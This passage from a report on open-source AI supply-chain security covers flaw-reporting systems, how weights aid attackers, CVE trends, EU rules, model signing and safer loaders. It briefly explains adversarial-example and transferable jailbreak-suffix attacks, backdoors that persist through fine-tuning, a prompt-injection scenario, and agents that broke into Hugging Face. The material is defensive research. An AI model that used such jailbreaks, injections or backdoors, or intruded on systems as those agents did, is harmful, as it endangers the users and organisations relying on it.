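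Many of the same people have since built part of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and introduced a new one. The existing forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and only 1 gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be a crime to keep even as evidence. The researchers found little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects the competitors' models.

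The FLARE-AI reporting form has six required fields. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. The form then produces a machine-readable report, which the person can download or send to any of dozens of developers, databases and security agencies, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in developing FLARE-AI, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it.

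Legal protection for researchers has also advanced. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and to support them if someone else sues them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. This limit matters less for open models, because a researcher can test a downloaded copy without touching anyone's servers.

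Longpre and colleagues acknowledge several objections. A collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is why FLARE-AI stores nothing, although every organisation that receives a report still has to protect it. Large companies can connect their software to the system more easily than small developers can. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Some users would report a jailbreak as a flaw, but thousands of people download uncensored models precisely because somebody has removed their refusals. Companies may disagree too. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) titled their study of companies' reward programmes with a quotation, "Abuse risks are often inherent to product features".

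The most important gap for Hugging Face is that FLARE-AI doesn't yet handle flaws that spread from one model to another through fine-tuning. The researchers list this as future work. A report about a popular open model would reach its developer but not the owners of its derivatives. No one has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

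### What openness gives each side

Publishing code or weights gives attackers and defenders the same material. With code, attackers can search many projects for the same mistake. *Simple Stupid Insecure Practices and GitHub's Code Search* (Go et al., 2023) tested how easy this was by turning a public list of insecure Python practices into text patterns and searching packages for matches. About 20 per cent of the packages had at least one match. The most widespread mistake was one that lets an attacker inject code, and packages still at version zero did worse. The paper concluded that using GitHub's search engine for attacks would be straightforward. However, a match isn't always exploitable, and a maintainer can run the same search and fix what it finds.

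With weights, the attacker gets a private laboratory. A standard attack on a model that classifies images makes a tiny change to an image so that the model gets it wrong. Let L(x, y) measure how wrong the model is about an image x whose correct label is y. In the simplest version of the attack, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would increase the error. The attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker who can only send images to a company's server has to estimate it from the answers, which takes many queries that the company might notice. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that when the weights are public, an attacker can prepare the image on a downloaded copy and use it against a system that runs the same model.

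Some of these attacks also work on closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to compute strings of nonsense text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings worked, less reliably, on closed chatbots such as ChatGPT. Access to a model's weights also makes it easier to find out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that this can help people as well as harm them, because a photographer could use the same method to show that a company had trained on their pictures without permission.

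Defenders benefit from openness too. Nearly all the research described in earlier sections on backdoors, chat templates and loading flaws needed access to weights, templates or source code. Users were able to notice that the Ultralytics package didn't match its repository only because both were public.

The balance between defenders and attackers still looks worse for weights than for code. Defenders who find a bug in code usually get it fixed for everyone who upgrades. If they find a weakness in published weights, the developer can release a better model, but attackers can keep studying the old one for as long as anybody uses it. But withholding the weights would also stop outsiders from checking the model, and wouldn't reliably stop attacks that transfer from open models.

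How much a jailbreak matters depends on who is using the model. Someone who runs an open model at home gains little from one, because they can retrain the model to drop its refusals altogether. But a jailbreak matters a great deal to a hospital that summarises notes with a model, if a stranger can send in a note that makes the model ignore its instructions.

### AI-driven bug finding in 2026

AI has made flaws in code much easier for both attackers and defenders to find. By spring 2026, the year's CVE count had reached 18,247, 27.9 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Jerry Gamblin, the security researcher who compiled the count, expected 70,135 by the end of the year, compared with 48,171 in 2025. FIRST, an association of security teams, had forecast about 50,000.

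More organisations can now assign CVE identifiers, so AI isn't the only cause of the rise in CVEs. CVE counts also leave out much of the extra work, because a report becomes a CVE only after someone has checked it. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, participants described sharply higher workloads and said automation had brought only limited relief. Maintainers were getting duplicates, false alarms and invented flaws, often in machine-written reports so long that the real findings were hard to spot. Some companies found flaws themselves, then received reports of the same flaws from outsiders months later. AI tools were also finding flaws in abandoned projects, with nobody left to receive the reports.

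AI also helps with repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80 per cent of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. A large bank can review fixes more easily than one unpaid maintainer can. Several speakers asked companies that rely on open-source projects to send patches along with their reports.

By August, the CVE Program had also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVEs to flaws that their models discover in certain software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Under the rules in the program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a person must validate each finding, and the companies should propose a fix where feasible. If the software's supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company can assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours, unless another authority has already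 done so. That gives volunteer maintainers very little time to respond. Under a separate rule, the companies are to notify maintainers before making a flaw public and minimise the time that users are exposed without a fix. The effect on maintainers and users therefore depends largely on which rule the companies follow when the two conflict.

More CVEs don't mean proportionally more attacks. Gamblin had made the highest forecast but gave a talk at the forum titled "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". Other speakers said published flaws were increasing much faster than the flaws attackers use.

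It is less clear how much AI has shortened the time between disclosure and attack. That time was falling before today's models existed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average at 32 days for flaws exploited in 2021 and 2022, and at five days for 2023. AI could plausibly shorten it further, especially for open-source software, because the fix is public and anyone can ask a model to compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. The 2026 figures here are counts of reports, not attacks, so they can't show how large this effect is.

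### The EU's reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy. Serious security incidents have similar deadlines. Manufacturers must also inform the affected users, a step that is missing for malicious models.

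Most open-source developers have no such duty. The law applies to products supplied commercially, so it excludes people who publish code without making money from it and people who only contribute to someone else's project. A company that builds a free library into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product, including the library.

*Open-source software stewards* fall between the two. They are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to projects meant for commercial use. They must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, and serious incidents that affect the systems they provide for development. They can't be fined for failing to report. The article that sets out their duties applies only from December 2027, so, read literally, the September deadline applied only to manufacturers.

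The Act doesn't mention model weights. It defines software as computer code, which fits a model's custom loading code but is a poor description of a file of numbers. A model that a hobbyist publishes for free would usually fall outside the Act anyway, but a company that sells a medical summariser would have to treat the model as part of its product. The Act's definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and doesn't distinguish between code and weights. A backdoor that criminals were using against hospitals would therefore probably count, even though it might never get a CVE.

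According to the Act's preamble, a site doesn't become a supplier of open-source software just by hosting it, so GitHub and Hugging Face have no general duty under this law to report flaws in what their users upload. Either company could still have duties for software it develops itself.

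## How common are known flaws, how far do they spread, and do they get fixed?

Lazarine and colleagues counted 6,751,739 automated warnings about possible flaws in open-source AI code across 39,115 GitHub repositories, but most of the warnings come from copies of a small number of projects.

### The 6.75 million findings

Lazarine and colleagues collected 3,393 repositories from 9,422 research papers published in 2021 and 2022, mostly at leading AI conferences. They found another 6,554 through the descriptions of 373,634 models they had collected from Hugging Face. They then added 111 repositories that Hugging Face publishes on GitHub, 28,067 forks of those, and 990 from a search for "huggingface".

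They ran three scanners on all this code: Bandit for Python, Flawfinder for C and C++, and Semgrep for files of any kind. Together the scanners make 277 checks, including checks for passwords left in the code, unsafe use of pickle, and database queries that an attacker could alter. The scans covered only code on GitHub, not the models' weights.

| Where the repositories came from | Repositories | Findings | Share of low severity | High-severity findings per repository |
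|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 3,393 | 324,695 | 75% | 14 |
| Hugging Face model descriptions | 6,554 | 510,346 | 90% | 5 |
| Hugging Face's own account | 111 | 1,915 | 7% | 6 |
| Forks of those 111 | 28,067 | 5,834,884 | 83% | 19 |
| Search for "huggingface" | 990 | 79,899 | 83% | 6 |
| All | 39,115 | 6,751,739 | 83% | 16 |

The forks account for 86 per cent of the findings. A fork starts as a complete copy, and many people never change theirs, so one careless line in a popular Hugging Face library may be counted thousands of times. Without the forks, 916,855 findings remain in 11,048 repositories, an average of about 83 per repository, including eight of high severity.

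The figures for the forks are also hard to reconcile with those for the originals. The 111 originals have 130 low-severity findings in total, so an exact copy of any one could have at most 130, yet the forks average 172. Some forks contain older code, and some owners add their own, but these differences would have to account for more than a million extra findings. The researchers may have scanned the two groups at different times or with different settings. They also report an average of 12 high-severity findings per fork, but their counts give an average of 19. Their suggestion that people who fork these projects preserve or introduce serious flaws therefore has little support.

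Scanners look for risky patterns in code but usually can't detect whether an attacker could reach that code, so a warning isn't a confirmed vulnerability. For example, a program that uses pickle only to reload its own files gets the same warning as one that loads files from strangers. Lazarine and colleagues do not estimate how many of their findings are real flaws.

Code published with research papers may be less secure than code behind Hugging Face models, since it has nearly three times as many high-severity findings per repository. But this comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code in each repository, and AI may not be the reason for the difference. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) applied Scorecard, a tool that rates a repository's security practices from 0 to 10, to 5,937 research software projects. Their median score was 2.9, compared with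 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation. Research projects maintained by a community or foundation scored 3.6. Academic AI code may be weak mainly because academics wrote it for a paper and then stopped maintaining it.

### Is AI code worse than other code?

Nobody seems to have run the same scanners on AI repositories and on non-AI repositories of similar size, age and popularity. Lazarine and colleagues had no comparison group.

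The closest substitute is *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* by Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025). They looked up known vulnerabilities in the Python packages that 52 open-source language models use, and compared the results with Alfadel, Costa and Shihab's 2023 study of Python packages in general.

| | Packages used by the 52 language models | Python packages in general |
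|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities studied | 890 | 1,396 |
| Median time from introduction to disclosure | 56.2 months | 39 months |
| Medium severity | 47.8% | 64.0% |
| High severity | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| Low or critical severity | 22.0% | 10.6% |
| Fixed only after disclosure | 28.0% | 40.9% |

Flaws in the packages behind language models appear to stay hidden for almost a year and a half longer, but a wave of reports about old code in one library, TensorFlow, could have raised the median considerably. Of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021, 200 were in TensorFlow, which is used to build neural networks and was then between five and six years old. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible together account for 71 per cent of the 890 vulnerabilities. Django and Ansible are general tools for building websites and managing servers.

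Liu and colleagues also conclude that the flaws in these packages are generally more severe, but their figures don't establish this. High and critical flaws together make up 34.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the language models' packages. For Python in general, 25.4 per cent are of high severity, and Liu and colleagues don't say how much of a further 10.6 per cent is critical, so the combined share could be anywhere from 25.4 to 36 per cent.

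The language-model packages do better on repair. Their maintainers had fixed 68.9 per cent of the vulnerabilities by the time of disclosure, and only 3.1 per cent never got a fix. Popularity may be part of the reason, because the unfixed flaws were in projects with far fewer GitHub stars. Fixes made after disclosure took a median of 25 days, or 15 for critical flaws.

GitHub's advisories allow another rough comparison. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools, and counted about 65 per cent of them as high or critical severity. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes associated with AI agents, gives a figure of 50.3 per cent for a reference group of 13,199 other advisories.

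A gap of 15 percentage points is worth taking seriously, but the two samples are not matched. The reference figure is weighted mostly toward advisories from 2026. Shifat and colleagues selected their advisories by keyword, which brought in 35 about packages unrelated to language models.

Much of the gap may come from the kinds of flaw involved. The most common types in Shifat and colleagues' sample were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization, all of which can let an attacker run commands. In Python packages generally, the most common flaw was cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker put a script into a web page that others view. In Liu and colleagues' data, 28 of the 30 cross-site scripting flaws had medium severity, while 24 of the 29 flaws that allowed arbitrary code execution had high or critical severity. AI software could therefore have a higher average severity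 without its developers being more careless. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of programming mistake specific to language models.

The types of flaw also seem to explain why, in one test, AI agents repaired a smaller share of known vulnerabilities in AI software than in other software. *CVE-Factory* (2026) tested 34 combinations of agent and model, which repaired 15.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities in AI software and 25.8 per cent of the others. A prediction based only on the types of flaw almost exactly matched the rate for AI software. The test included only 19 AI vulnerabilities, so a modest difference that flaw types don't explain could have gone unnoticed.

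Newer AI projects may be worse at fixing vulnerabilities than the established packages that Liu and colleagues studied. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities, 98 of them specific to language models, in 77 open-source projects for building and running such models. Digregorio and colleagues cite it as finding that only 56 per cent of the vulnerabilities had fixes available.

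It is hard to say whether that is unusually low, because the figure for ordinary software has changed quickly. *X.js* (2026) examined advisories for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. The share without a recorded patch fell from 44 per cent in 2021 to 6 per cent in 2026. A fair comparison would need projects of similar age in the same year.

### Where flagged models end up

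A flaw in a model spreads when people use the model in their own programs or build new models from it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as vulnerable in January 2026. They searched GitHub for files containing the models' exact names, and Hugging Face for Spaces that used the models and for new models built from them.

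| Place | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Derivative models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

These figures measure how far the names of flagged models have spread, not how many people are in danger, because Protect AI also flags harmless models. The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

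A program that mentions a model may not load it. Nguyen and colleagues excluded test files and everything not written in Python, which left 1,156 files in 817 of the original 5,040 repositories. None of the recurring code patterns they identified in these files included a check of the model's hash or origin.

The researchers also found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model through a function that could trigger the flaw, and judged that 553 lacked the relevant protection. At 48 places, the program explicitly allowed the model's own Python files to run. But the count also includes programs that omit PyTorch's weights_only setting, which are at risk only where an old version of PyTorch or another library leaves that restriction off. The researchers did not run the programs, so the number of places an attacker could exploit is unknown.

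### A sentiment classifier and its derivatives

Apart from test files, the most-mentioned flagged model is a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, an automation tool. Its developers named the model in a plug-in and then published container images that included the plug-in, so people who run those images may not know about the classifier.

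Other people had made 24 derivatives of the model. Together, these had 11,925 downloads, more than half of the downloads for all 419 derivatives in the study. Only four of the 24 had moved to Safetensors, while the others still used the older ".bin" format. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of them, and several of those they had checked carried warnings about what their pickle files import.

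Protect AI flagged the original because its pickle file could run code during loading. Nguyen and colleagues at one point call flagged models confirmed malicious, but they report no harmful payload in this one. The example therefore shows how long a risky format can persist, but it isn't evidence that malware spread.

A few models also account for much of the spread. The image-recognition model YOLO11 had 100 direct derivatives, BARTBana_v5 had 50, and medalpaca-7b, a language model for medical questions, had 32. Together with the classifier's 24, these make up almost half of the 419.

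Protect AI's database also flagged 43 of the derivatives, about a tenth. More may have inherited a problem, because a derivative that nobody has scanned has no flag. Some of the 43 may not have inherited theirs, since two developers can independently choose the pickle format.

### What a derivative inherits

When someone fine-tunes a model, a program loads the weights into memory, adjusts them, and writes them to a new file. Some problems survive this process and others don't:

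| Problem in the original | What normally happens in a fine-tuned copy | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored as a pickle | The copy may use the same format | Save the weights again as Safetensors |
| Malicious instructions in the pickle | They run on the machine of whoever makes the copy, but don't get into the new file | Clean that machine and replace its keys |
| A flaw in custom loading code | The copy includes the same code, or refers to the original repository for it | Correct every copy of the code |
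| A malicious chat template | The copy usually includes it | Replace the template |
| A backdoor in the weights | It may survive, though further training can weaken it | Retrain from a clean model, or stop using the copy |

Most of these repairs are easy once someone knows about the problem. Saving a classifier's weights in another format takes minutes and doesn't change its answers. A backdoor is much harder to fix, because the owner of a derivative would have to find a clean model and repeat the fine-tuning, and might no longer have the training examples. Quantizing a model involves no further training on clean data, so it is even less likely than fine-tuning to remove a backdoor by accident.

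### How a fix reaches users

When a package has a fixed version, Dependabot can send an alert and open a pull request that changes the version number. The developer then only has to check that the program still works and accept the change. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites research in which dependencies were less outdated after projects adopted Dependabot.

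The warnings also come sooner than they used to. According to *X.js*, advisories for Node.js packages up to 2018 typically appeared 162 days after the patch. The gap fell to 64 days in 2021 and is now only days. Attackers who studied a new patch used to have months to exploit the flaw before most users were warned about it.

Some language-model projects use this process well. Of the 100 merged pull requests about vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues found, 79 updated a package, a median of 11 days after the safe version came out and 502 days at the slowest. But these pull requests came from only 9 of the 52 projects, mostly the popular ones, so the median leaves out the other 43.

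If the owner of the sentiment classifier replaced its pickle file with a Safetensors one, programs that load the classifier by name, without specifying a commit, would normally get the new file the next time they check Hugging Face. No developer would have to approve an upgrade, so the fix could reach these users faster than a package update would.

A fix to the original classifier would not reach its 24 derivatives. Each derivative's owner would have to hear about the problem and fix their own copy, and then the owners of anything built from that copy would have to do the same. Container images containing the old weights and copies on offline computers would also stay unchanged. Neither Hugging Face nor the classifier's owner can recall a file that someone has already downloaded.

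Old versions of ordinary software packages also stay on people's machines, but tools can recognise them by name and version number. Models still lack an equivalent of Dependabot, though Nguyen and colleagues point out that a few shared download functions handle models for many frameworks. So a warning in those functions would cover a large share of programs that use models.

A tool can trace a flaw from a model to its derivatives only if it can identify them. Hugging Face lets owners name a base model in the metadata, and they did so for 22.2 per cent of the flagged models. Some of the rest must be original models with no base to name, so the figure doesn't show how many owners left the information out.

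Links between models and their source code are often missing too. In their earlier study of developers' discussions, Nguyen and colleagues looked at 687,653 models with at least one like and one download. Only 179,045, about a quarter, had descriptions with possible links to other sites. They extracted 8,972 distinct connections between Hugging Face and GitHub projects from these descriptions, though many models may share one GitHub project. If the university group corrected a mistake in the medical summariser's training code on GitHub, people with the old weights might have no way to learn that the correction concerned them.

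### Users who stay on old versions

Even when a fix is available as an ordinary package update, many people don't install it. Keras 3.9.0, released on 5 March 2025, fixed the first loading flaw that Digregorio and colleagues had reported. They counted Keras downloads from PyPI between that day and 26 March. Version 3.9.0 was downloaded most, followed by two versions from 2023, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000. No other release in the Keras 3 series reached 500,000.

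The researchers call this a hint rather than a rigorous proof. Three weeks is a short time, and automated systems account for many downloads. A download of an old version also does not show that its user was exposed to this particular flaw. Many of these users may not have chosen an old Keras, because older versions of TensorFlow automatically install matching versions of Keras. They would have to upgrade TensorFlow as well to get the newest Keras, and risk breaking a working model. AI developers also have reason to avoid upgrades because they often need to reproduce earlier results exactly.

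Ordinary software projects are often slow to update their dependencies too. The 2024 catalogue of dependency problems cites a study of 4,600 GitHub projects in which 81.5 per cent had outdated dependencies. Of the language-model projects that Liu and colleagues studied, 33 specified which package versions they needed, and 25 of those (75.8 per cent) allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability.

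The two percentages are similar but measure different things. An outdated package may have no known vulnerability, and a project may never use the vulnerable part of a package. Liu and colleagues also counted a range such as "version 2 or later" as vulnerable if any version in it was, although an installer would normally pick the newest. Of the requirements for one exact version, which avoid this problem, 19.8 per cent were for a vulnerable version. These figures are not evidence that AI developers update their packages more slowly than other programmers do.

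## Which software defences work for AI assets?

A model repository is a set of files that one person publishes and another downloads, so many measures that protect packages can also protect models. The hospital can check that its medical summariser is the one the university group released, and can restrict what the files do on its machines, but none of these measures checks what the model has learned.

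### Pinning an exact revision

*Pinning* a dependency means requesting one exact version instead of the newest. A developer pins a package by its version number and can also record the file's hash. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends a setting in the installer pip that rejects any download with the wrong hash. Many installers save these choices in a *lockfile* so every machine gets the same versions.

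Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that publishers on Hugging Face use version tags inconsistently, so it is safer to pin a model by its commit identifier, a long string computed from the repository's contents. If the owner changes a file, the new commit gets a different identifier, and programs pinned to the old one still get the old files. If a model's custom loading code comes from a second repository, that code needs its own pin.

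Pinning protects people from later changes, whether an attacker makes them with a stolen token or by re-registering an abandoned account. It doesn't help anyone choose a trustworthy version, and it keeps old flaws in place until someone changes the pin.

Another precaution is to wait before installing a new release. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious package versions. Refusing releases less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious ones. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, now waits one day by default, though it accepts a newer release if no older one meets the version requirement.

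Waiting before using a new release helps only if somebody discovers the attack in the meantime, which seems to take longer on Hugging Face than for ordinary software. The reverse-shell model had been online for three days when Ali and Case found it, and most of the 41 malicious models they identified were still there months later.

### Signing a model, step by step

A *signature* is a short code that a publisher computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file was signed with that secret key. The check fails if even one number in the file has changed.

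In June 2025, OpenSSF published a standard way of signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration, the chat template and any Python files.
2. It writes a *manifest*, which, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, lists each file's path and hash.
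3. It signs the whole manifest and stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
4. The user downloads the model and the signature file. The user's program hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the manifest.
5. The program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher. Only then should the user load the model.

Publishers can manage their own signing keys or use Sigstore, a free service that lets them sign with an existing login, such as a company email account. It issues a short-lived certificate for that identity and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that signing an asset and checking its signature each take one command.

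The identity check in the last step matters because an impostor can validly sign a fake model under another name. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells users to specify the IBM email address they expect on the signature.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, according to *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. Google's Kaggle has tested automatically signing models when people upload them.

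Signing can protect against tampering at the hub, during a download or on the user's disk, the three cases that Gan and Ghodsi (2025) consider in *Sentry*. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had altered one of IBM's Granite models, anyone who checked its signature would have noticed, unless the agents had also obtained IBM's signing credentials.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that checking a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. Downloading that much takes about 13 minutes even on a gigabit connection, so a single check adds only modestly to the wait. The delay matters more to a company that wants to check dozens of models a day, or to check each one every time it loads. Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes models on the GPU instead, up to 269 times faster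 than their baseline.

A signature proves who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. If the university group unknowingly trained its summariser on poisoned documents, its signature on the backdoored model would still be valid. Signatures on ordinary software have the same limitation. Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer of xz and could sign its releases legitimately.

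### Provenance and trusted publishing

Registries can also record how a package was made. A *build attestation* is a signed statement of which repository, commit and workflow produced a release. It often accompanies *trusted publishing*, in which a maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, it proves its identity and receives a short-lived token with narrow permissions. As PyPI's *Introducing trusted publishers* (2023) points out, maintainers then don't need to store or share a permanent token that attackers could steal.

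Hugging Face introduced a similar login for automated workflows on 8 June 2026, in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*. The announcement mentions no attestation that downloaders could check. Four days later, according to its *Changelog* (2026), the company gave enterprise customers accounts for automated programs, with tokens that grant only the access each program needs.

When an attacker uploads a release with a stolen token, as in the March attack on LiteLLM, the release lacks the attestation that the project's own workflow would have produced. This protects users only if their installer rejects the release. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional pnpm rule that blocks any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. The rule flagged 17 of the reconstructed malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to get 15 of those past it by adding the missing evidence.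 Only 17.5 per cent of the npm packages attacked since April 2023 had any earlier evidence to compare with.

The rule also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The rule can't distinguish a maintainer's hurried release from one published by an attacker using the maintainer's stolen token.

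An attacker who controls the project's workflow, as in the Ultralytics attack, can get a genuine attestation for malicious code. npm now offers *staged publishing', in which a person must approve the release with a second login factor. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, new configurations have allowed staged publishing by default since 3 September 2026, and maintainers choose whether to also allow direct publishing.

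### How many publishers sign their work?

The only direct comparison of signing on Hugging Face and on package registries uses data from 2023. The table shows those data beside more recent figures for ordinary software.

| Where | Date | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 2023 | Signed files | 97.1% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 2023 | Signed image tags | 1.0% |
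| PyPI | 2023 | Signed files | 0.2% |
| Hugging Face | 2023 | Signed commits | 0.1% |
| Public code repositories | 2026 | Signed commits | 17.6% |
| npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems | 2026 | Packages with build attestations | 2.0–6.6% |

The first four rows come from Schorlemmer and colleagues. They found that about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits on Hugging Face were signed, and the site accepted only 296 of those signatures as valid. A signed commit also guarantees less than a signed model, because the signature covers only one change and the commits before and after it may be unsigned.

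*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted signatures on 5.87 billion commits, mostly to ordinary code. GitHub automatically signs changes that people make on its website, which may explain part of the gap between 17.6 and 0.1 per cent.

The attestation figures come from *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) and cover whole registries, including abandoned packages. Among packages that regularly publish new releases, Santos-Grueiro found attestations for 43 per cent on npm and 40 per cent on PyPI.

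Nobody seems to have counted the signed models on Hugging Face since the OpenSSF standard appeared. Their share has probably risen, given IBM's signatures, but we can't tell by how much.

### Compressed copies lose the signature

Many people run a quantized copy of a model rather than the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the original publisher's signature doesn't cover this copy, because quantizing creates a new file with a different hash. They write the process as

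Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantized file and T is the program that makes it. W is the original weights, θ the recipe for how many bits each part gets, C the calibration data, M the tokenizer, template and other settings, and E the environment in which the program was built and run. A signature on W doesn't determine which Q is correct.

Whoever converts W into Q could sign Q. The signature would prove who made Q, but not that Q is a faithful copy of W, because someone who had inserted a backdoor could also produce a valid signature. To check that the copy is faithful, an outsider has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

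Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that recorded everything needed to reproduce its files exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. For four repositories, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published details alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe, 7 of the 8 files they tried matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors.

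Debian, a Linux distribution, has made over 96 per cent of its packages reproducible, but this took a decade. Language registries are much further behind. Independent rebuilding confirmed about 27 per cent of sampled npm packages without attestations and 32 per cent of those on PyPI, even allowing for harmless differences, based on figures from Solarin and colleagues. Liu and Tsai used a stricter test, so their result of zero for models doesn't show that models are far less reproducible than packages.

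An exact match shows that nobody tampered with the model during conversion, but the original could still contain a backdoor, possibly one that activates only after quantization.

### Bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions and licences. When someone discloses a flaw in a package, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its programs contain that package.

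Companies find these lists hard to use. At the 2024 meeting that Rahman and colleagues describe, practitioners said they required the lists from suppliers mainly to comply with government rules. Suppliers didn't always update the lists when the software changed, and the lists often left out the dependencies of dependencies. Companies could verify a list only by taking the product apart, so they mostly had to trust the list.

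An AI bill of materials also covers the model. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* divides the bill's contents into models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Much of this information may already be in a model card, but in prose that programs can't easily use.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. A tool from the security organisation OWASP compiled each document from the information available in the model's repository and scored it out of 100. The average was 54.3, but this overstates how much publishers disclosed, because 20 of the points are for basic fields such as the document's own serial number. The documents contained only 19.5 per cent of the information expected from a model card.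 A licence appeared in 73 per cent and a dataset in 39 per cent.

These scores measure what the repositories disclose, not how many publishers supply a bill of materials. Nobody seems to have counted how many do so on Hugging Face, npm or PyPI.

Even a complete AI bill of materials would be less useful for models than for packages, because the main public lists of flaws and malware don't cover individual malicious models. Until one of them does, it mainly helps a company find its own copies of a model after learning of a problem some other way.

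### Safer formats and stricter loaders

The simplest protection against code in a weights file is a format that can't contain code, such as Safetensors. If an older model is available only as a pickle, users can restrict which functions the file may call.

PyTorch's weights-only loader uses the same short allowlist for every library, and it could not fully load 15.4 per cent of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. Their own loader, PickleBall, generates an allowlist for each library from that library's source code.

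To build its list of permitted functions and classes, PickleBall starts with the Python class that defines the kind of model the user expects. If the class has its own \_\_reduce\_\_ method, PickleBall permits the function that method returns. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and repeats the process for the types of data the class contains, and the types inside those, until it finds no new ones. This takes about 14 seconds per library and needs repeating only when the library changes.

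The result is two lists, one of what a file may import and one of what it may call. In the tests, most libraries' files could import between 750 and 1,100 functions and classes but call only about 60. PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module during loading. If a file imports anything that isn't on the import list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops the program only if something tries to use it. A model with harmless leftovers from training can therefore still load.

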